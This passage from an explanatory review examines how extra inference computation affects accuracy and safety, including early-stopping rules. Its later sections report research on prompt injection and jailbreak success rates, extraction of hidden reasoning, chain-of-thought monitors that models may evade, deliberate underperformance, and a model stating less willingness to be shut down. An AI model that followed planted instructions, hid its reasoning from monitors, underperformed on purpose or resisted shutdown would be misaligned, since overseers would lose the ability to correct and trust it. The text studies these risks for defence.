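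An exact checker would do well in both cases, since ten attempts include at least one right answer 97% of the time. Using a good judge also makes it possible to find a right answer that is too rare to win a vote, but a bad judge can reject an answer that nearly every attempt agrees on. Voting works poorly when a question has many possible answers, because the votes are spread thinly. It can't choose between essays or pictures, since no two are the same.

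## Deciding when to stop

Stopping each run at the right moment would avoid much of the harm from extra computation, but the best stopping point differs from question to question. The ideal rule would stop a reasoning model while its answer is right, which requires knowing the correct answer. A usable rule has to rely on signs visible during the run, such as the model's confidence.

### What early stopping gains and loses

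Suppose a model spends 10,000 tokens on each of 100 questions, and we check its answers after 4,000 tokens and again at the end:

| After 4,000 tokens | At the end | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 54 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 22 |

Full reasoning gets 72 questions right, and stopping every run at 4,000 tokens gets 60. The ideal stopping rule gets 78, because it continues on the 18 questions where more reasoning corrects a wrong answer and stops on the six where more reasoning would change a right answer to a wrong one.

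A usable rule might stop 80% of the runs whose current answer is right and 20% of those whose answer is wrong. It would avoid 4.8 negative flips on average and lose 3.6 positive ones, so accuracy would rise to 73.2%. If it stopped 30% of the runs with wrong answers instead, it would lose 5.4 positive flips and accuracy would fall to 71.4%. Both versions would save about a third of the tokens.

Positive flips are three times as common as negative ones here, so the rule raises accuracy only if it stops right answers at more than three times the rate of wrong ones. This is hard early in a run, when most flips are positive, and stopping later saves fewer tokens. The model may also have low confidence in the six right answers that would turn wrong, and a rule based on confidence would then tend not to stop in time to keep them.

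### Accuracy along a fixed run

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much better an ideal stopping rule could do. They had six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters each generate 16 runs per question on AIME, MATH500, GPQA and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. They cut each run about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. All 16 answers followed the same reasoning, so the share that were correct shows how good the reasoning up to that point was.

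Let L(k) be the number of reasoning tokens before cut k, P(k) the share of correct answers there, and n the end of the run. If k* is the earliest cut with the highest share, then

overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)

accuracy loss = P(k*) − P(n)

For example, if an 8,000-token run peaks at 15 correct answers out of 16 after 3,000 tokens and ends at 13, the overthinking ratio is 62.5% and the accuracy loss is 12.5 points. These are the averages over the six models:

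| Problems | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.4 |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 |

Wasted length is a poor predictor of lost accuracy. MATH500 had the most waste and the smallest loss, and the two measures were weakly negatively correlated (−0.33) across the 24 pairs of model and problem group.

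As with the earlier gains from ideal stopping, luck probably inflates the accuracy loss. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 50% at each of 20 cuts, about as many as in an average GPQA run. With 16 answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy will be about 73% by luck, so the measured loss will be about 23 points even though the chance of a correct answer never fell. Guan and colleagues found signs of this in their data, where the average loss was 11.1 points with four answers per cut and 9.0 with all 16. It might fall further with more answers.

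Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether such declines exceed chance. They stopped runs at random points, collected eight answers at each, and estimated how large the drops would look if accuracy never really fell. The actual drops were larger by 1.2 points on average. This average covers all pairs of stopping points, so it isn't directly comparable with the 9.0 points, but it suggests the real decline is fairly small.

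Guan and colleagues also compared three kinds of ideal rule, all of which use the answer key. Full reasoning was 72.3% accurate:

| The ideal rule chooses | Highest accuracy | Token budget needed to match full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none for each question | about 73% | 71% |
| A token limit for each question | about 76% | 35% |
| A stopping point for each run | about 81% | 14% |

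The result for token limits depends less on luck because each limit applies to all 16 runs of a question. It suggests that knowing the right limit for every question would add at most about four points. Gaining the other five points would require knowing how each run was going, and some of those five are probably due to luck.

They then adapted one published method of each kind. Each of the three did worse than the ideal rule of its kind, even though the comparison did not count the computation needed to produce the stopping signals.

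### Stopping when the answer seems settled

Many rules interrupt the model to ask for a trial answer. A well-known one is DEER, which *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes. It works as follows:

1. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", the software has it give a trial answer.
2. The software averages the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of that answer.
3. If the average is above a threshold, the reasoning ends. Otherwise it continues from where it was.

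Other rules stop when successive trial answers agree. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, compared several methods and added their own, PUMA. A small network first looks for reasoning steps that repeat the previous one. PUMA asks for trial answers only at those points, and normally stops if two in a row agree and the model is very confident in both. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, averaged over five tests:

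| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 81.7% | |
| Stop when trial answers agree | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Stop when the trial answer is confident (DEER) | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| PUMA | 82.5% | 28.2% |

Agreement alone was a very poor signal for when to stop here, probably because a model can repeat the same early guess several times. PUMA's small gain in accuracy depends on the 2024 AIME, where it solved two more of the 30 problems. On the other four tests, its accuracy fell by about 0.8 points on average.

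Trial answers also cost tokens. With a Llama model on GPQA, DEER used about four times as many tokens as full reasoning.

ThinkBrake, from Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, needs no trial answers. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning with that of the most likely other token, and stops if

log( p(other token) / p(end marker) ) ≤ 0.1

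so the other token can be at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ideal stopping, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained 8 points on average on mathematics and tool-use tests. With ThinkBrake, its accuracy on six mathematics and science tests fell from 83.7% to 79.7%, though on tool use it rose from 84.3% to 86.6%.

A stricter threshold for stopping a model's reasoning early loses less accuracy but saves fewer tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a small classifier to predict whether a model has reached its final answer. One threshold kept 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning and saved 39% of the tokens, while a stricter one kept 98% and saved 26%.

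### Predicting difficulty beforehand

A system can also set the token budget before the model starts. Min and colleagues tested Plan-and-Budget, which splits a problem into parts and gives more tokens to the complex ones. Qwen3-30B scored 59.6% with 54% fewer tokens. Giving every question the same word limit saved about as many tokens but scored 54.3%, so judging the difficulty helped. Both methods still scored more than 20 points below full reasoning.

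*The Zero-Step Thinking* treats choosing whether to reason as a harder form of early stopping, because there is no reasoning to examine yet. Even an ideal rule for choosing between full reasoning and none would raise accuracy by less than a percentage point, so its main benefit would be using less computation.

### Training a model to use the right length

Training can change how long a model reasons. According to Raschka, the reward used to train DeepSeek-R1 depended only on the final answer and its format, so it did not reward the model for stopping once it had found the answer. A length penalty lowers the reward for longer reasoning. If the penalty is too strong, the model may learn to stop before it has solved the problem.

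Another approach is to train a model to follow a requested length. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests a version of this method called L1, in which each training prompt includes the instruction "Think for N tokens", with N drawn at random between 100 and 2,048. Effort levels give users coarser control over length, but users still have to choose a level without knowing how much reasoning a question needs.

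In one study of audio models, training turned a loss from reasoning into a gain. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, started with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which was less accurate when it reasoned than when it answered directly, and got worse as its reasoning got longer. They trained it with the reward

R = 5 · correct + format + consistency + keywords + (1 − length/256)

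The consistency term measures how many words the reasoning shares with the question and the answer. The keywords term counts phrases such as "therefore" and "compared to", as well as audio vocabulary. These are process rewards, which score the reasoning as well as the answer. A model could earn some of these rewards by using the right words without reasoning any better. The last term is the length penalty.

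The table shows accuracy on about 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds:

| Training | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 65.2% |
| Rewards for correct answers and format only | 74.5% | 74.6% |
| Process rewards added, no length penalty | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Full reward | 73.7% | 77.1% |

Rewarding correct answers was enough to stop reasoning from doing harm, and adding the process rewards made reasoning helpful. The length penalty then raised accuracy with reasoning by only 0.6 points, or about six questions, and lowered the accuracy of direct answers by 1.3 points. However, with the penalty, the model did best with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

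Fan and colleagues tried length limits of up to 250 tokens and reported the result for whichever limit scored best on the test itself, which slightly favours reasoning over direct answers. The untrained model had the same advantage and still did worse when it reasoned, so the evidence that reasoning hurt the model before training is fairly convincing.

### Stopping too soon

Ending the reasoning before the model has solved the problem is called underthinking, and it can reduce accuracy far more than overthinking does. When Guan and colleagues removed the reasoning entirely, average accuracy was 36.3%, half of what full reasoning achieved. Reasoning too long lowered accuracy by at most nine points. The loss from underthinking also depends on the problem. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 96.6% to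 94.8% on school mathematics, but from 95.0% to 70.0% on AMC competition problems.

Under the stopping rule DTSR, the model rates the sufficiency of its reasoning from 0 to 100 and stops only at 100. DTSR shortened the output of three Qwen3 models by 29% to 35%, while accuracy changed by −0.9, +0.4 and −0.1 points. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) reports that another rule reduced token use by about 25%, with an average accuracy loss of no more than 2%.

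Stopping rules did worse when Nguyen and colleagues tested ten of them on the same stored runs from five models. A variant of DTSR lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on mathematics and science from 80.2% to 52.9%. The variant asks for the rating within the reasoning instead of in a separate prompt, which may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues retrained a learned rule from *TERMINATOR* (2026), and it lowered another model's accuracy from 76.6% to 28.6%. For most of the rules, stopping too early was the main cause of failure.

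Their results cover 135 combinations of rule, model and subject, across mathematics and science, programming, and factual questions. Stopping early gave higher accuracy than full reasoning in only 17 of them, including one of the 50 for mathematics and science. Seven of the 17 gains came from one cautious rule that saved few tokens, and only five of the 17 were larger than one point. Song and colleagues had better results with ThinkBrake, which raised accuracy in 14 of 36 comparisons on mathematics and science but lowered it in 19.

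Current stopping rules can save tokens, but they rarely make answers more accurate. Some of the savings may not be real, because a model can continue reasoning in its final answer after the software has ended the reasoning section. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this in nearly half of the early stops with Qwen3.5-4B.

### Choosing the number of denoising steps

For image models, a user can generate held-out samples with several step counts and choose the smallest count beyond which quality stops improving. That count depends on how quality is measured. In a test of Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Asynchronous Denoising Diffusion Models for Aligning Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), one measure of how well pictures matched their prompts peaked at 40 steps and ImageReward peaked at 60, though neither changed much after 40. The best count can also vary by prompt. In *StepSaver*, Yu and Barad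 (2024) trained a language model to predict from the prompt whether a picture needs 30 or 50 steps. On 2,757 held-out prompts, this gave an FID (lower is better) of 48.7, compared with 50.1 for a fixed 50 steps and 48.1 for 100, and generation took a third less time than with 50. But FID moved up and down between 48.1 and 50.7 for fixed counts from 40 to 100, so the improvement over 50 steps could be chance. *Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation* (2025) predicts the quality each step count would give for a prompt and weighs it against the computation required. *Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) also fits the number of steps to the prompt, and reports fewer steps on average with little loss of visual quality.

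## Whether more inference computation makes answers safer

A correct answer can still be unsafe. A model might reason at length and solve a chemistry problem that it should have refused to discuss. The evidence on accuracy therefore doesn't show whether extra computation makes answers safer. Two earlier results conflict. Ouro gave less harmful responses with more loops, perhaps only because it became less able to help, while GPT-4o added security flaws to programs as it kept revising them.

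The main reason to expect safer answers is that a model with more time can check whether its rules apply. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests and to ignore instructions that strangers hide in web pages. A model that answers at once may not notice that a rule applies. OpenAI (2025) gave this reason when it released o3 and o4-mini, which can reason about OpenAI's safety policies before responding to a risky request.

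For more reasoning to make answers safer in general, four things have to be true:

1. Longer reasoning helps a model recall its rules and apply them to the case at hand.
2. The extra reasoning serves those rules and not some other aim.
3. Attackers can't read the reasoning or steer it.
4. A trend measured with short reasoning continues with longer reasoning.

Experiments support the first claim fairly well when the rules are clear. Each of the others has at least some evidence against it.

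### Applying clear rules

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. In the simplest task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore all text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and used it to try to get a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one.

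For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the share of successful attacks tended to zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most settings when a model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. Resistance to a collection of 35 known attacks also rose almost steadily, even though the score counted only the worst 10% of responses to each request. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

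They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers found 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers then tried every attack at the other four levels:

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed for a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
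| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts to succeed at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but the three levels in between were about equal. Even at the highest level, an attacker with a success rate of one in 22.6 would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 99% of the time.

The second row may exaggerate the benefit of more reasoning. The 80 attacks used to test the lowest reasoning level had all succeeded against higher levels, while the 80 used to test the highest level had all succeeded against lower ones. If attacks that succeed against higher levels are generally stronger, the lowest level had the harder test.

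More reasoning gave little protection when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules. Attackers could often get related information by removing the harmful intent from a request, and they needed only a few attempts at any level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the automatic grader, which counted some answers as harmful that OpenAI's policies may allow. If they are right, the models applied their rules correctly, but longer reasoning still can't settle a case that the rules leave open.

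The paper compares the model to a judge and its rules to the law. A judge with more time may apply a clear law more reliably, but someone still has to write the law. A model also has to know its rules and distinguish its instructions from the material it is working on. The experiments test only whether more reasoning helps a model apply rules it already knows to unfamiliar cases.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting the reasoning short or adding "Wait" to extend it. Over that range, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and the share of attempts in which it protected a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%.

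The prompts explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions, so the rule was again clear. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to refuse a harmful request, extra reasoning made little difference, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every budget. Part of the gain on the clearer tasks may also come from models doing badly when software cuts them off after 100 tokens, before they have finished restating their instructions.

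### Robustness before reasoning

A model can't apply a rule to something it has misunderstood. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point to an o1 experiment in which more reasoning helped only a little. Pictures with small changes designed to mislead AI models fooled a version of o1 that accepts images 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

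They propose that extra inference computation helps more when the model's training data resemble the parts of the attacked input. A model trained on altered pictures can still read one well enough to follow its instructions, so extra reasoning can help. Under this hypothesis, extra reasoning mainly helps models that are already fairly robust.

To test the idea, McDonald and colleagues used three related models that answer questions about pictures. One had no training on attacked pictures, one had some and one had a lot. Their average scores on four tests under attack were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5. An attacker then altered a picture step by step to make each model produce a hostile sentence that was printed in the picture. The researchers ran the attack with and without an instruction to ignore any text in the picture.

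The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means that the model was less likely to produce the sentence:

| Training on attacked pictures | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| A great deal | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction clearly helped only the most robust model. Each figure averages just two runs, and the results for the model with no such training varied a lot. The experiment also changed the instruction, not the amount of reasoning, so it supports the hypothesis indirectly, by showing that a rule is little help to a model that can't act on it.

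A more direct test used InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model that accepts images. Extra reasoning made it only slightly more robust, but the same extra reasoning helped significantly more after the researchers retrained the part of the model that processes images. For an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model's reasoning included 28 mentions of the snout. The original model's reasoning included four mentions and the conclusion that the snout was absent, and its answer was wrong.

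This agrees with the earlier finding that more reasoning rarely supplies a detail that a model missed in an image. In self-refinement, by contrast, weaker models tended to gain the most. If a developer relied on longer reasoning instead of training against attacks, the models most vulnerable to attacks would benefit least.

### Stated willingness to be turned off

Even a model that understands a situation may use its extra reasoning for something other than applying its rules. Gema and colleagues looked for signs of this with multiple-choice questions about safety. In a typical question from one set, the model's developers have built a better assistant and plan to unplug the current one. The model can answer that it is okay with this or that it isn't.

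As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed between 71% and 72% for DeepSeek R1.

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question on the grounds that an AI has no feelings about its own future. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to lose the ability to help people and often questioned whether this reluctance was real. At 1,024 tokens, it already expressed some preference for continuing, but in more practical terms, so some of the change may come from turning reasoning on rather than making it longer.

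This doesn't show that longer reasoning gave the model an aim of its own. The question is about how the model feels, so more reasoning is likely to produce more introspection. In one long response, Sonnet 4 objected to the shutdown because it thought objecting was the more honest answer. It may have been following a rule about honesty and so scored lower on a test of something else. The models also only made statements and had no opportunity to resist a shutdown.

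Gema and colleagues chose this set for closer study because its trends were clear. Most of their other safety tests gave flat or noisy results. On questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models did worse once they started reasoning, but longer reasoning made little further difference. With so many combinations of model and test, a few clear trends could appear by chance. The result on this set is a good reason to test safety at several reasoning lengths, but it is weak evidence that models generally become less willing to accept a shutdown as they reason.

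### Consistent and scattered errors

If longer reasoning led a model to pursue another aim, its errors should become more consistent, because the same aim would push it in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking models the same questions many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

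Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half averages 10, so it has no bias and a variance of 4. Both models have an average squared error of 4, but the error-incoherence is 0 for the consistent model and 1 for the scattered one. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a version of this formula based on KL divergence.

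The researchers tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more scattered on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so they compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had more scattered errors than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

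By contrast, requesting more reasoning through a larger budget slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. So length itself probably doesn't make errors more incoherent. As in the earlier example of confused attempts, something that goes wrong in an attempt may make it both longer and less predictable.

These results count against the idea that long reasoning usually leads models towards a consistent wrong aim. But the tasks had well-defined targets, and Hägele and colleagues don't think training had given the models a goal meaningfully different from those targets. They worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers trained a capable model towards the wrong goal.

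Error-incoherence can also rise while total error falls. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the total error halves while error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. The researchers saw bias fall faster than variance when they trained networks of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. Larger networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to approach it steadily.

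Errors that vary from one attempt to the next can still be dangerous. The usual remedy is to average several answers to a question, which divides the variance by the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini, using groups of up to 32 answers. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting the wrong files.

### Reasoning that attackers can read

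The gains that Zaremba and colleagues found depend on what the attacker can see. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the final answer. Wu and colleagues also examined the reasoning, which users of open models and some commercial ones can read, and counted an attack as successful if the harmful or secret content appeared anywhere in it.

By this measure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 resisted about 90% of planted instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but less than 20% with 16,000. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60%. The models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

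Wu and colleagues argue that each extra token is another chance to reveal the content, just as each extra attempt is another chance to find a proof. If the chance is 0.01% per token, the content appears in about 1% of runs with 100 tokens, 10% with 1,000 and 80% with 16,000.

However, this measure can only move in one direction, because continuing a run can't remove the content once it has appeared. The direction of the trend was therefore almost certain before the experiment, and only its size is informative. Counting a problem as solved if any provisional answer was correct had the same flaw, but it made models look better rather than worse.

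Whether this is the right measure depends on what the attacker wants. It is right for attackers seeking secrets, because someone who has read a password in the model's reasoning doesn't need to see it in the final answer. It is also right for dangerous instructions that a model works out in its reasoning and then leaves out of its reply. But someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change what the model finally does. Wu and colleagues accept that the decline is less worrying in practice for this kind of attack. Their tests of final answers showed models getting better at ignoring planted instructions.

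Hiding the reasoning removes much, but not all, of this risk. In a public contest, attackers made o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described protecting exact reasoning traces as important for cyber safety and listed resistance to their extraction among its measures of progress.

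Hiding the text also doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons, because an unsafe action could do damage before the model reconsiders. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call outside software from within their reasoning, then planted instructions to make unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted 100% of these attacks with 100 tokens, but about 87% with 8,000. The calls were simulated, so the size of the effect may be different for an agent with real tools.

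### Attacks on the amount of reasoning

Attackers may be able to steer reasoning that they can't read. Zaremba and colleagues found that a prompt could make o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. The larger o1-preview was much more resistant. Developers can detect this kind of attack by watching for unusually short reasoning.

Some attacks had the opposite effect and drew a model into long, unproductive reasoning. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length. Confusion may explain both the length and the failure, as with other runs that grow long without a request for more reasoning. Requesting more reasoning reduced the average risk, but an unexpectedly long run at a given setting was a warning sign, so a developer can't assume that a particular run is safe because it used a lot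 of computation.

### Trends beyond the tested range

The effect of more reasoning on safety can reverse as reasoning gets longer. In one of the arithmetic tests by Zaremba and colleagues, the attacker wanted the model to multiply the correct answer by seven. With very little reasoning, the attack failed, probably because the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions either. With somewhat more reasoning, the attack succeeded more often, and with still more, its success rate fell towards zero. Tests of only the shortest lengths would have suggested that reasoning makes models less safe.

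The trends measured by Wu and colleagues and by Gema and colleagues may not hold for much longer runs. The largest budgets in their tests were about 16,000 tokens, while developers now recommend high effort for programming runs with budgets in the millions, more than 60 times as large.

A small risk can also remain when the measured success rate is zero. If an attack fails in all 300 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker who tries 1,000 times would expect about ten successes.

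Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose that every web page an agent reads contains a planted instruction. At low effort, the agent reads five pages and has a 2% chance of following the instruction on each. At high effort, it is more careful and has only a 0.5% chance per page, but it reads 50 pages. The chance that it follows at least one instruction rises from 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵) to 22% (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), even though the chance per page is four times lower. Tests with a single document would show only the per-page improvement.

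### Overseeing longer reasoning

Longer reasoning could also improve safety by giving people, or other AI models, more to check. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this requires that a person can read and follow the written reasoning, and that it contains the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. A monitor can then find any reasoning the model needed to carry out a harmful action.

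OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports the main evidence that length helps. It used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, in which a second model, the monitor, had to predict something about the first model's behaviour. In some, the researchers changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to detect whether the hint had affected the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the first model had used to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated on a programming task.

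Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. Exceptions included a test of whether models adjust their views to please the user, where monitoring worked very poorly.

Part of the reason seems to be that the monitor has more text to read. When the researchers asked a model follow-up questions about what it had done, its new reasoning helped the monitor, especially if the model had reasoned little the first time. The answers alone helped less.

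OpenAI also found that a smaller model at high effort could be about as capable as a larger one at low effort, and easier to monitor. A larger model can do more work internally for each token it writes. Choosing the smaller model uses more inference computation and gives up some capability, which the researchers call a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because they trained each model only once and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend.

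Written reasoning doesn't have to record every step for a monitor to follow it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies large numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can still follow the calculation if it can fill in that step.

They also corrected an error in the earlier study. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, monitoring had seemed to get worse late in training. By then the models had almost stopped underperforming, so the test mostly counted random wrong answers as deliberate ones. The corrected method uses some of the samples to decide whether a hint had a real effect and the rest to score the monitor. Under this method, the late results are too unreliable to report.

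Monitoring might not work if a model tries to hide something. In a separate study, OpenAI tested how well models can control what appears in their written reasoning, and found that they became worse at it as they reasoned for longer. This favours long reasoning for monitoring, since a model that can't control its reasoning will have trouble keeping a plan out of it.

More recent tests of leading models by the UK AI Security Institute are less reassuring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

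凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, says that newer models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. Even newer models have difficulty keeping this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words, which agrees with OpenAI's result. The tests don't show how often models hide their reasoning without such an instruction.

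The same tests measured how much models can do without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take the same student about six minutes.

As models become able to do more without writing it down, the link between longer reasoning and better oversight weakens. A harmful plan has to appear in the text only if the model needs the text to work it out. A higher effort setting may still produce more text for a monitor to read, but that text is less certain to contain the plan.

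Guan and colleagues committed OpenAI to reporting monitorability in future system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, for as long as it remains an important layer of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability that covers models under normal conditions, models that try to evade a monitor, and an outside evaluation by the UK institute. Because users can choose how much a model reasons, these evaluations are most useful if developers run them at every effort level they offer, along with the tests of refusals and resistance to attack.
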